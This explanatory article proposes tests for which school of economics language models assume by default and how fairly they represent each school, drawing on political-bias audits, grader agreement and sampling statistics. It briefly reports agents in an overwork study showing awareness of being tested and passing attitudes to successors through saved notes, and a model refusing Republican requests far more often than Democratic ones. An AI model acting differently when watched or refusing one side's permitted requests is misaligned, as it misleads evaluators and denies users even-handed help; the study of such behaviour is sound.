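OpenAI has revised the document since that October 2025 version. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values, including honesty and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and judged them philosophically and practically similar. That judgement covers the document as a whole, so the rule about proportionate attention may still have changed.

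Anthropic relies more on whether each side would recognise its own views. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Anthropic's model, Claude, should be able to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. Claude should also represent multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and avoid offering unsolicited political opinions. Developers who build products on Claude do not have to follow these standards. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) repeats the aim that political answers should be comprehensive, accurate and balanced.

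These rules are about politics, and they leave gaps in disputes between schools of economics. Mainstream economists may have a consensus that Marxians and Austrians reject, and it is unclear whether such a consensus counts under the rule. Neutral terms are also hard to find. "Surplus value" and "return on capital" can refer to the same 300 in the chair workshop, and each term implies a theory of where the money came from. A model can start with a plain description, such as "what the owner keeps after paying for wages and materials", and then give each school's name for it.

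An answer can be balanced on policy without being balanced between schools of economics. One example in OpenAI's 2025 document is a question about whether taxes on the wealthy should rise. The approved answer gives revenue for public services and fairness as reasons for, and lost investment, weaker growth and capital flight as reasons against. A mainstream economist could have written both sides. A Marxian would ask how the wealthy came to own what the government would tax, and a post-Keynesian would ask whether saving by the wealthy holds back total spending, but the answer addresses neither question.

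## How can a test detect which school a model assumes when nobody asks?

Researchers can find a model's default framing by asking it everyday economic questions that name no school. Economists from all five schools then record how the model explains its answers. Researchers who test models for political bias have already solved many of the practical problems.

### Collecting the questions

The best questions come from real users, because economists who invent their own may write exam questions instead. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, show how to find them. They started with 1.77 million opening messages that users had sent to chatbots, picked out 32,100 in English that concerned political issues, and grouped these to identify 212 issues, such as AI regulation. They also recruited graduate students to turn requests for writing help into templates. The students removed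 the issue and any phrase that favoured a side, but kept the spelling mistakes. A request for a "positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about", followed by a blank.

To test default framing, researchers could search similar logs for questions about prices, pay and automation, such as "Will robots lower my pay?" or "Why is my rent so high?" They would drop any question that mentions a school or an economist, and leave out instructions such as "you are an expert economist", which could steer the model towards the mainstream.

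A question can still favour one school after its technical terms are removed. Rewriting "How much surplus value does my boss take?" without the Marxian term gives "How much of what I produce does my boss keep?", which still assumes that the worker produced all of it. "What decides how much of a company's income goes to wages?" is more neutral. "Do nurses earn less because they have fewer skills?" contains no technical terms but suggests a neoclassical answer. Economists from every school should therefore read the draft questions and mark any that lead towards one explanation.

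The rejected questions can still be used to check the test. If coders find no more Marxian answers to the "surplus value" question than to its neutral version, either the wording doesn't affect the model's answers or the coders are missing Marxian explanations. Reading a few answers would show which is true.

### Asking in several wordings and languages

A test that uses only one prompt wording can give a misleading picture of a model's default. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. Each model argued each side of a topic and also wrote about it neutrally, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. About 88% of the variation was between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. This variation was just as large when the researchers removed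 the randomness from the models' choice of words, so it came from the wording of the prompts rather than from chance.

Asking five wordings once each should therefore reveal more than asking one wording five times. The prompts in that study also varied the genre and the aspect of the topic, so simple paraphrases of a question about pay would probably change the answers less. Researchers could check this on a small set of questions by repeating the same wording several times and comparing the variation between repeats with the variation between wordings.

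*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that when the instructions left an economic choice open, every model showed a measurable attitude to risk, but that attitude changed with how the researchers presented the options. Similarly, if a model explains pay by skills under one wording of a question and by bargaining under another, it has no stable default on that question. Röttger's team counted a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its answers took the same stance. All eight of their models had one on at least 70% of the issues. Researchers could apply the same threshold to schools of economic thought.

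Language also affects models' answers. Amayuelas's team found that, of the variation that wording did not explain, 62% was related to language and 12% to the choice of model. Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic, so adjusting every German answer by the same amount, for example, would not correct for it. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that translating a prompt changed models' stances more than the other methods it tested. But in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance stayed the same under every method.

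Translating a question can introduce a theory's assumptions. The German word for an employer, *Arbeitgeber*, literally means "work-giver", and Friedrich Engels complained in 1883 that economists were using it for the person who takes other people's labour. Amayuelas and colleagues used only one translation of each phrase, so they could not separate the effect of a language from that of the translator's choices. Two independent translations of each question would help separate them. Portuguese would be a good language to include, since most of the Brazilian economists in Iazdi's survey placed themselves at the heterodox end of the scale.

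### What the coders record

The coders read each answer without knowing which model wrote it. They record the causes it cites, what it takes for granted and whether it says that economists disagree. These invented answers to "Will robots lower my pay?" show how the form works:

| Answer | Causes it cites | What it takes for granted | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Robots may take over some of your tasks, but they also make firms more productive, which raises demand for skills that machines lack." | Tasks, productivity, skills | The extra output will find buyers | Neoclassical |
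| "If wages fall across the economy, people buy less and firms hire less, and nothing guarantees that the jobs will come back." | Total spending | Lower prices won't make up for lost wages | Post-Keynesian |
| "The law may give your union a say in how the firm shares the savings. If not, your pay depends on how scarce your skills are." | Bargaining rules, scarcity | The employer decides whether to buy robots | Mixed |
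| "Nobody knows yet. Take a course and keep your CV up to date." | None | Pay depends on the worker's own skills | None |

The last answer offers no explanation, so coders should not assign it to a school. But its advice assumes that workers can protect their pay by improving their skills, and coders would miss this if their form covered only causes. None of the four answers says that economists disagree.

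Spotting such assumptions takes practice. In *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), a study of news coverage, two researchers built a list of frames from 100 articles in two rounds, looking beyond the explicit wording. Economists from the five schools could do the same with 100 trial answers. They would agree on which causes count towards which school, revise the rules where they disagreed, and settle them before reading the main sample. Coders can use the schools' marker words to help them notice an explanation, but should not base the code on them.

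A test should also ignore political tone when deciding which school an answer assumes. In The Wire, the computer scientist Subhamoy Maitra points out that Marxism is a systematic framework for analysing capital, labour and crises, and cannot be reduced to complaints about overwork. An answer that says "your boss is greedy and you deserve more" is therefore not Marxian unless it also explains profit by the work that employees do beyond what their wages cover.

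How a report counts answers coded "mixed" or "none" can change its headline result. Suppose coders label 390 of 1,000 answers neoclassical, 110 as belonging to other schools and 500 as "none". Neoclassical answers are 78% of the answers assigned to a school but 39% of the total. Reporting only the 78% figure would make the model look much more committed to one school than it is.

If five coders each read 1,000 answers at three minutes per answer, the reading would take 250 hours in total. Researchers could cut this to 130 hours by having all five read 200 of the answers and assigning each of the other 800 to two coders from different schools.

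### How far the coders agree

Coders can agree often just because one code is very common. Suppose 78% of answers are neoclassical, 11% institutionalist, 6% post-Keynesian, 4% Marxian and 1% Austrian. Two coders who handed out these labels at random in the same proportions would agree 63% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

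If the coders agree on 81% of answers, κ is (0.81 − 0.63)/(1 − 0.63), or about 0.49. If they agree on 85%, it is about 0.60.

These values are realistic for judgements about text. Two people who labelled the values in open-ended survey replies for *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reached 0.49, and the two English-speaking raters in *Clash of Languages* reached 0.60. Judging whether an answer is for or against something is easier. The two people who did this for *IssueBench* disagreed on only 14 of 500 answers.

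Iazdi's economists had no shared definition of "orthodox" and "heterodox", so researchers should expect some disagreement between coders to follow school lines. They could check for this by using two coders from each school. If the two Marxians agree with each other, and so do the two neoclassical economists, but the pairs disagree, each pair is probably applying its own definition consistently. Averaging the codes would hide this, so it is better to publish results separately for each school's coders.

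A language model could do the coding much more cheaply, but repeating its judgements adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) had seven models judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference answer. On the main set of questions, ten judgements by the same model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misreads an answer usually misreads it again. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, the model assigned codes more liberally than the human coder, which in this test could mean finding a school in answers that have none. A model grader might also treat neoclassical assumptions as common sense and choose "none". Comparing its codes with the economists' codes on a few hundred answers would reveal both problems.

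### A worked example

Suppose researchers ask a model 200 English questions, each worded five ways, and coders can assign every answer to one school. The numbers in this example are invented.

| School | Answers | Share (p) | −p × ln p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neoclassical | 780 | 0.78 | 0.194 |
| Institutionalist | 110 | 0.11 | 0.243 |
| Post-Keynesian | 60 | 0.06 | 0.169 |
| Marxian | 40 | 0.04 | 0.129 |
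| Austrian | 10 | 0.01 | 0.046 |

Normalised entropy summarises how evenly the answers spread over the schools. It is the sum of the last column divided by the natural logarithm of the number of schools:

normalised entropy = 0.78 / ln 5 = 0.78 / 1.61 = 0.48

(The sum equals the neoclassical share only by coincidence.) A model that always used one school would score 0, and one that used all five equally would score 1. A score of 0.48 means the answers are about as varied as an even split between 2.2 schools.

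The score does not show which school dominates. A model with 78% Marxian answers and 4% neoclassical ones would also score 0.48, so researchers should publish the shares alongside the score. The score also does not distinguish a model that always explains rent with one school and wages with another from a model that varies its explanation of each. A user who asked the same question again would be likely to see another school only with the second model.

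The 1,000 answers are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. If a model explains nurses' pay by scarce skills in one wording, it will probably do so in the others. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the usual correction, where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question and B is the number of answers per question:

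effective number = total answers / (1 + ρ × (B − 1))

With a correlation of 0.5 and five answers per question, the effective number is 1,000/(1 + 0.5 × 4), or 333. The 95% margin of error for the neoclassical share is then:

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 333) = about 4.5 percentage points

With 1,000 independent answers it would be 2.6 points. The margin for the entropy score is about 0.07.

Researchers can get the same margin more simply by calculating the neoclassical share for each question and then computing the standard error from those 200 shares. *GYROval* (2026) cites this recommendation and warns that treating repeated answers as independent is a known statistical error.

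The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but real tests show the same problem. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of the people that models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones.

Adding questions reduces the margin much more than collecting more answers to each question. In the worked example, asking each question 20 times instead of five would quadruple the number of answers but reduce the margin only to 4.2 points. Spreading the original 1,000 answers over 500 questions, with two answers each, would reduce it to 3.1 points.

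The range for a rare school needs a different formula because the usual one can give negative values. For the Austrian share of 1%, the usual formula gives −0.1% to 2.1%. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that Anglin found more accurate for shares near 0% or 100%, gives 0.4% to 2.8%. The test can therefore show that Austrian explanations are rare, but it can't reliably distinguish a model that gives them 1% of the time from one that gives them 2% of the time.

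Two models are easier to compare if both answer the same questions. Some questions lead every model to give neoclassical answers, and subtracting one model's share of such answers from the other's on each question removes this shared effect.

### What to compare the result with

An even spread is the right target only under the equal-space standard. For most other purposes, researchers need to know how people answer the same questions. They could collect textbook passages and ask working economists to write 150-word answers for a member of the public. If they mixed these texts with the model's answers, the coders would judge them all the same way.

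Suppose 92% of the textbook passages and 70% of the economists' answers are neoclassical. The model, at 78%, would be less neoclassical than the textbooks but more so than the economists. If the economists' share also had a margin of 4.5 points, the 8-point gap between the model and the economists would have a margin of about 6.4 points, so the true gap could be from about 2 to 14 points.

The choice of economists could easily change the result. A sample from the top ten American departments would probably give more neoclassical answers than one from Brazilian graduate programmes, and choosing between them means deciding whose views should count. Publishing several baselines would let readers make that choice themselves.

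A baseline can also show whether a model overrepresents the majority view. *Generative Agents and Expectations* (2025) raises the possibility that models default to the most common interpretation, which is often the mainstream one. If economists explain a particular wage gap in neoclassical terms 70% of the time, a model that mirrored them would do so in about 70% of its answers, while a model that always chose the most common explanation would do so in nearly all of them. The two models would give similar answers where almost all economists agree, so questions that divide economists are the most informative.

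### Existing and new policies

A model's advice on a policy can depend on whether the policy is described as new or already in place. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives the example of a political staffer asking about pausing wind turbines during bird migration, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but also advised against repealing it when it was already policy.

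The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this kind and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, and collected 28,800 responses from six chatbots. The chatbots supported about 70% of existing plans and 34% of new ones. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation. Two newer models showed the same pattern.

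ScholarPeer reports no strong sign of the effect in advice about recipes or home heating. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that the results were clearest for policy.

In a test of default framing, the same habit could look like a preference for a school. A model might answer no, citing job losses, when asked whether to introduce a minimum wage, but yes, citing workers' spending, when asked whether to keep one. Coders would record a neoclassical answer and a post-Keynesian one, although only the starting point had changed. Marxian proposals for worker control and Austrian proposals to abolish central banks would both be new policies in most countries, so a model that is cautious about change would reject them whichever school it otherwise favored.

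The Waterloo study measured recommendations, so nobody knows whether explanations shift in the same way. Researchers could reduce the risk by asking mostly "why" and "will" questions. Where they ask what a government should do, they could include both versions and report the results separately.

### What a chatbot remembers about the user

A chatbot with memory may not give every user the same default. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, tested this with 160 ChatGPT users in five US states just before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension asked each question in the user's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which ones had used memory.

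ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers subtracted its ordinary variation:

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting

The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. These results are preliminary, and the shift is small. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

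Framing also depends on emphasis, such as whether an answer about low pay puts skills or bargaining power first. A chatbot might therefore give more Marxian explanations to a student who has spent a term discussing *Capital* with it than to other users. The Princeton audit measured party slant, so its results don't show how large this effect would be, but researchers could reuse its design with economic questions.

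The main test should use new accounts with memory off, so that it measures the model's default rather than its response to a particular user. It should cover both the consumer app and the developer interface, because companies add instructions and tools to their apps that can change the answers.

### Overworked agents

The work a model has just done can also affect its answers. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Imas, Hall and Nguyen, 2026) describes the experiment behind the headlines about Marxist AI. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each session, the model was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document.

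Half the agents got clear feedback and quick approval. The others had to revise adequate work five or six times while the manager said only that it still did not fully meet the requirements. The researchers also varied the pay, how polite the manager was, and whether poor performers risked being shut down and replaced. Afterwards, the agents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with political statements.

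After repetitive work, agents' belief in the legitimacy of the system fell by about 2% to 5% of the scale. Claude changed most, by 0.6 standard deviations, and was the only one of the three models to become noticeably more supportive of redistribution and unions. Unequal pay, rude managers and threats made no large difference. These changes were smaller than the headlines suggested; when Fortune (2026) covered the study in March, it asked whether AI might be Marxist.

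The survey could not have answered that question because it covered unions, inequality, redistribution and merit, but not what determines wages or where profit comes from. The researchers also accept that the agents might have been playing the part of frustrated workers, and some of the agents' writing showed awareness that they were in a study.

In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote notes for future versions of themselves. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but new agents that read notes from overworked predecessors also expressed more radical attitudes, even though their own work was easy. If agents save notes between tasks, an earlier task could therefore affect their answers about wages in a later test.

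To avoid such effects, researchers should ask every question in a new conversation with no saved notes. They could then ask some of the same questions after an hour of easy work and after an hour of pointless revisions. If the agents complained more but still attributed low pay to scarce skills, the work would have changed their tone but not the school they assumed.

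## How can a test show whether a model represents every school well when asked?

A tester can ask a model to make each school's case on the same questions, then have economists from each school check the answers given for their own. Tests of political bias usually only compare the answers with one another, which can show whether a model makes a stronger case for one side but not whether it represents either side accurately.

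Requests for a particular view may be more common than requests for a verdict. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations with its model Claude from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations, and more often asked for information such as where candidates stand on an issue. If people treat economics the same way, many will ask what Marxians think about wages without asking whether Marxians are right.

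### How paired prompts work

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that uses pairs of requests that differ only in the side they ask for. In one pair, the sides are Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The test combined 150 topics in US politics with nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, reviews of evidence and funny stories, to make 1,350 pairs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, judging for each pair whether A was better, B was better, or both were similarly helpful. It gave each option a probability, and a pair counted as even-handed if "similarly helpful" got more than 50%. The grader compared arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, and explanations on coverage, clarity and accuracy.

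A model that refused every request could get a perfect score for even-handedness, because two refusals are equally unhelpful. Anthropic therefore counted refusals separately. It also rated how much answers acknowledged opposing perspectives, on a scale from 1 (a confident, one-sided argument) to 5 (so many caveats that the position is hard to find).

Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46% of its answers and Llama 4 in 31%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%.

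Newer models have since replaced all of these. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. By October it was reporting 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the AI-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result. If Anthropic used the same 1,350 pairs, about 14 failed, and the 99% figure doesn't show whether all 14 disadvantaged the same side.

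The site also ran 36 pairs of its own. Two graders from other companies judged Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. Those results are compatible with true rates from 82% to 100%, so the test is too small to confirm or contradict a score of 99%.

Averaging can also hide unequal treatment. Anthropic averages the results for refusals and opposing perspectives over the two answers in a pair. A model that added heavy caveats to 80% of its arguments for one side and none for the other would score 40%, the same as a model that added them to 40% of its arguments for each side. Because an objection in every paragraph would weaken a Marxian case, a test of economic schools should publish a separate rate for each school.

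### Why the Washington Post found something different

In mid-2026, the Washington Post asked six models political questions and checked whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers and 43% of Claude Opus 4.8's contained only left-leaning arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time.

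These results are compatible with Anthropic's because the models had different tasks. Anthropic asked models to make the case for each side, while the Post asked questions and left the models to decide which arguments to include. A model could write equally good essays for and against government health insurance, but mention only the arguments in favour when a user asks whether the United States should adopt it.

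The Post's instructions also affected its results. Models had to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test and removed the restrictions one step at a time:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8: left-leaning arguments only |
| --- | --- | --- |
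| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions on length or style | 34% | 9% |
| No such instructions and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

With the Post's instructions, the rerun found a figure similar to the Post's for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude. One instruction was not to give "the essay" a title, and the rerun's author suspects that the word "essay" encouraged one-sided arguments, though the measured effect was within the margin of error. Some questions were fringe, such as whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory, which most Republicans would reject too. The author kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans the right-leaning one.

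A test of economic schools could go wrong in the same ways. A thirty-word answer would leave six words for each of the five schools. A request for "the Marxian case for abolishing all markets tomorrow" would measure how well the model defends a position that few Marxian economists hold. Testers could apply a similar rule and drop any position that fewer than 30% of a school's adherents support.

An answer can mention a school's view without presenting it well, for example by giving the Austrian view one sentence followed by three sentences of rebuttal. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 rescored the answers more strictly, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left at least slightly, although only 21% failed to give right-leaning arguments serious consideration.

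### From two sides to five schools

Five schools make ten pairings, such as Marxian with Austrian or neoclassical with institutionalist, so 30 questions give 300 pairs of answers. The model only has to write 150 answers, one per school for each question, because testers can compare each answer with the other four to the same question.

The choice of questions could easily favour one school. Institutionalists have no general theory of price, so 30 questions about prices would make them look badly represented whatever the model wrote. To avoid this, economists from each school could nominate six questions that their school addresses. Testers could then check whether the model does better on the questions that neoclassical economists chose.

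The test's prompts should be worded like real requests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that uses prompts representative of the many ways people use ChatGPT. In economics, a student might ask for "the Marxian explanation of low pay", while a hostile user might ask for "the Marxist nonsense about wages". The answers may reasonably differ in tone, but both should contain the same theory.

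Testers also need to record which answer was worse. Suppose half of a model's 30 Austrian answers are clearly worse than the answers for all four rival schools, and every other comparison is a tie. Those 15 answers make 60 comparisons uneven, so the model is even-handed on 240 of 300, or 80%. But the Austrian school does worse in all 60, which is half of its 120 comparisons. A reader who saw only the 80% might think the model was slightly uneven towards everyone.

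One criterion Anthropic's grader uses is whether the evidence given for both sides is similarly strong. This does not transfer well to economics, because economists have tested some schools' claims far more than others. If a user asks what research supports the claim that goods that take longer to mature sell for more per hour of labour, an honest answer may be short. A model could match the evidence for a well-studied neoclassical claim only by exaggerating. For requests about evidence, a better test is to compare the answer with a list of studies drawn up by the school's adherents.

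The biggest gap is accuracy. Consider this invented answer to a request for the Marxian case:

> Marx showed that employers cheat their workers by paying them less than their labour-power is worth. This theft is the source of all profit, and it is why nurses struggle while bankers prosper.

A model asked for the Marxist account of profit might say that owners profit only by paying workers less than the value of their labour-power. This misstates Marx's theory, in which owners can profit while paying that value in full. But the answer is clear and forceful, and a longer version could easily match a neoclassical answer in length and detail. A grader who compared only evidence and persuasiveness could call the two answers similarly helpful. Even a grader who looked for accuracy would miss the error without knowing Marx's theory.

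### Questions set by adherents

Adherents can test for such errors by writing factual questions about their own school. The most useful questions are those a model would answer incorrectly if it relied on a common misreading of the school.

| School | Question | Answer | Likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neoclassical | If workers earn their marginal product, does the theory say they deserve no more? | No, it explains the wage without judging it | Treating the explanation as a moral claim |
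| Marxian | Can owners exploit workers while paying the full value of labour-power? | Yes | Equating exploitation with underpayment |
| Post-Keynesian | Can weak spending hold down employment in the long run? | Yes | Giving the New Keynesian view, in which prices eventually adjust |
| Austrian | Does a chair get its value from the labour that made it? | No, the labour gets its value from the chair | Reversing the direction |
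| Institutionalist | Did Oliver Williamson belong to the school of Veblen and Commons? | No | Confusing it with new institutional economics |

A question is usable only if adherents of a school agree on the answer. The author of each question could give it to several colleagues from the same school and drop it if more than one in five disagree. Researchers should also keep some questions private, because developers may train later models on any that appear online.

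Raw scores are hard to compare across schools, because some adherents will write harder questions than others. Testers can correct for this by giving the same questions to other adherents and to economists from outside the school:

relative score = (model − outsiders) / (adherents − outsiders)

Suppose a model answers 80% of the Marxian questions correctly, while outsiders average 50% and adherents 90%. The model has closed 30 of the 40 points between outsiders and adherents, so its relative score is 75%. On the Austrian questions it gets 85%, but outsiders average 75% and adherents 95%, so its relative score is 10/20, or 50%. The model's relative score is therefore lower on Austrian economics, even though its raw score is higher.

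A model can know the facts about a school and still argue its case badly. Short questions do not show whether the model can choose the points that matter, put the steps of the argument in order and answer an objection as an economist from that school would.

### Can adherents tell the model from a colleague?

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, which someone passes by stating an opponent's view so well that the opponent's side cannot tell them from a real supporter. He adapted it from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Anthropic names passing the ideological Turing test as a goal for Claude, but its paired prompts do not measure this, because the grader does not belong to either side.

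To run this test on economic schools, testers would ask Marxian economists, for example, to write 150-word answers to some of the 30 questions, and ask the model to answer the same questions as a Marxian would. Other Marxian economists would then see one answer from an economist and one from the model, in random order, and say which one the economist wrote. The model passes if they are right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

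A small test is too easy to pass. If judges are right in 10 of 20 cases, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so the model might be quite easy to identify. If they are right in 200 of 400, the range narrows to 45–55%, though it would be wider if the judges saw the same few answers many times.

Judges might also recognise the model by its style, such as tidy paragraphs and stock phrases, even if they find nothing wrong with the theory. Testers can ask judges to mark the sentence that led to their verdict and explain why. They can also include imitations by human economists from other schools for comparison. If Marxians can tell a colleague from the model 70% of the time, but from a neoclassical economist imitating a Marxian 80% of the time, the model is a better imitator than the human outsiders, although it has not passed.

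A rate well below 50% is also a problem. It means judges often take the model for the real Marxian and the colleague for the imitation. A model could achieve this by using "surplus value" and "labour-power" in every sentence, while working economists write more freely. Users would then get a purer version of the school from the model than from the school's own members.

### The same argument under another name

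A model might state a school's case accurately but treat it more sceptically than a rival's. A source-swap test can detect this by showing the model the same statement under different authors' names, as Javdani and Chang did with economists and students. Testers could ask the model to rate the argument from 0 to 100, or ask for a summary and count the caveats in it.

Suppose a model scores a paragraph arguing that wages depend on the bargaining rules in each industry. It gives the paragraph 70 when no author is named, 72 when the author is "a neoclassical economist" and 61 when the author is "a Marxian economist". The Marxian label lowers the score by 9 points, and the neoclassical label raises it by 2. Without the unnamed version, testers would see the 11-point gap but would not know that most of it came from the Marxian label.

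Models are easier to test this way than people, because a person who has read a paragraph under one name will remember it, while a model can read it under every name in separate conversations. A model may recognise a famous quotation and know who really wrote it, so adherents should write new paragraphs in words that don't identify a school. The paragraphs should also contain the whole argument, since a reader who can't check the reasoning can reasonably trust the author's reputation instead.

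No one appears to have published a source-swap test of language models using schools of economics, but the 36-pair political test included something similar. The Stochastic Parrot asked GPT-6 Luna ten times for an email to a neighbour on behalf of each US party. The model declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once.

Repeated trials were needed to see this clearly because, at those rates, the model would treat both requests alike in about a third of single trials, declining both (0.7 × 0.1 = 7%) or writing both (0.3 × 0.9 = 27%).

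### What an average hides

These invented scores show how the parts fit together. The first column gives the share of a school's 120 comparisons in which its answer was at least as good as its rival's. The second gives the share of factual questions answered correctly, assuming that every school's questions are equally hard. The third turns the ideological Turing test into a score:

Turing score = 100 − 2 × (distance of the identification rate from 50%)

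A model that judges identify 50% of the time scores 100, and one that they identify 80% of the time scores 40.

| School | Comparisons | Facts | Turing score | Average | Points lost under the school's name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neoclassical | 100 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 0 |
| Austrian | 95 | 91 | 90 | 92 | 3 |
| Marxian | 95 | 89 | 86 | 90 | 9 |
| Post-Keynesian | 90 | 84 | 84 | 86 | 2 |
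| Institutionalist | 70 | 58 | 40 | 56 | 1 |
| All schools | 90 | 83 | 79 | 84 | 3 |

Researchers should publish the lowest score and the spread between the highest and lowest, because an average can hide poor representation of one school. This model's overall score is 84, but its lowest is 56 and the spread is 41 points. A model that scored 84 for every school would have the same average but would serve a student of institutionalism far better.

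Reporting the lowest score also removes an incentive to leave schools out. A developer could raise the average on this test from 84 to 91 by dropping institutionalism, without improving the model.

Some of the spread between schools' scores is due to chance. If a model represented five schools equally well and each score had a standard error of 4 points, the highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 9 points on average. A gap of 41 points is far too large to be due to chance, but a gap of 10 might be.

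The separate columns help explain a low score. The institutionalist answers do least badly in the comparisons but worst when institutionalists read them. This would be expected if the model often summarised Williamson's new institutional economics instead. In that case, the model would need better knowledge of Veblen and Commons rather than longer answers.

The last column stays out of the average because its target is zero. It shows that the model rates an argument 9 points lower when a Marxian makes it, even though the model presents the Marxian case well. A developer who looked only at the averages would try to improve the model's knowledge of Marx, which is already good.

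### Who can grade the answers?

Model graders are cheap, but they may share the default that the test is meant to measure. They may rate a neoclassical answer as clearer and better supported than an equally good Marxian one, or accept a textbook caricature of Marx because they learned the same one.

Anthropic checked its grader by having GPT-5 score the same answers to 250 prompts. The two graders' results had a correlation of 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing perspectives and 0.82 for refusals, where 1 would be a perfect match. These correlations compare each model's overall scores, so they don't measure whether the graders agree about particular answers.

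Anthropic tested only six models, so one outlier can produce a high correlation between graders even if they disagree about the other five. Suppose another grader had given Llama 4 the same 66% as Claude did, but had ranked the other five models in reverse order, with GPT-5 at 97% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 89%. The correlation between the two graders would still be 0.90, higher than any of the published figures.

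Agreement on individual pairs is more informative. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on whether the answers were even-handed for 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for people in a similar exercise. But most pairs were even-handed, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.55. Together with the 92% figure, this implies that the models would have agreed on about 82% of pairs by chance. Anthropic warns about this imbalance and recommends comparison with human agreement instead.

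Graders can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If two graders made mistakes independently, 92% agreement would imply that each was right about 96% of the time. But suppose 30 of 100 Marxian answers misstate Marx, and both graders catch only the same three. They would agree on all 100 answers and miss 27 of the 30 errors. Shared mistakes are plausible because models from different companies learn from similar text and gave Gürdal and Torul similar answers on economic policy.

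Graders can also apply the same rules differently. When Anthropic looked into the largest disagreement between its graders, over Llama 4, it found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex, while Claude marked these pairs as uneven. In a test of schools, a model that answered a request for the Austrian case with "economists have many views on this" might therefore pass with one grader and fail with the other.

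The LessWrong rerun had a similar problem. Claude Fable 5 accepted only 85% of GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements, mostly because it more often counted an answer as covering both sides when the answer discussed right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. Clearer instructions could reduce such disagreements, but they could not give a grader the knowledge to judge which account of Marx is correct.

Members of the public can judge political slant. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. But few users could tell whether an answer about Marxian economics confuses labour with labour-power. A test needs adherents to catch such errors, because they know both the theory and the ways outsiders usually get it wrong.

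A test of this size would not take adherents much time. If six economists from each school each read the model's 30 answers for that school, at three minutes per answer, the reading would take 45 hours in total.

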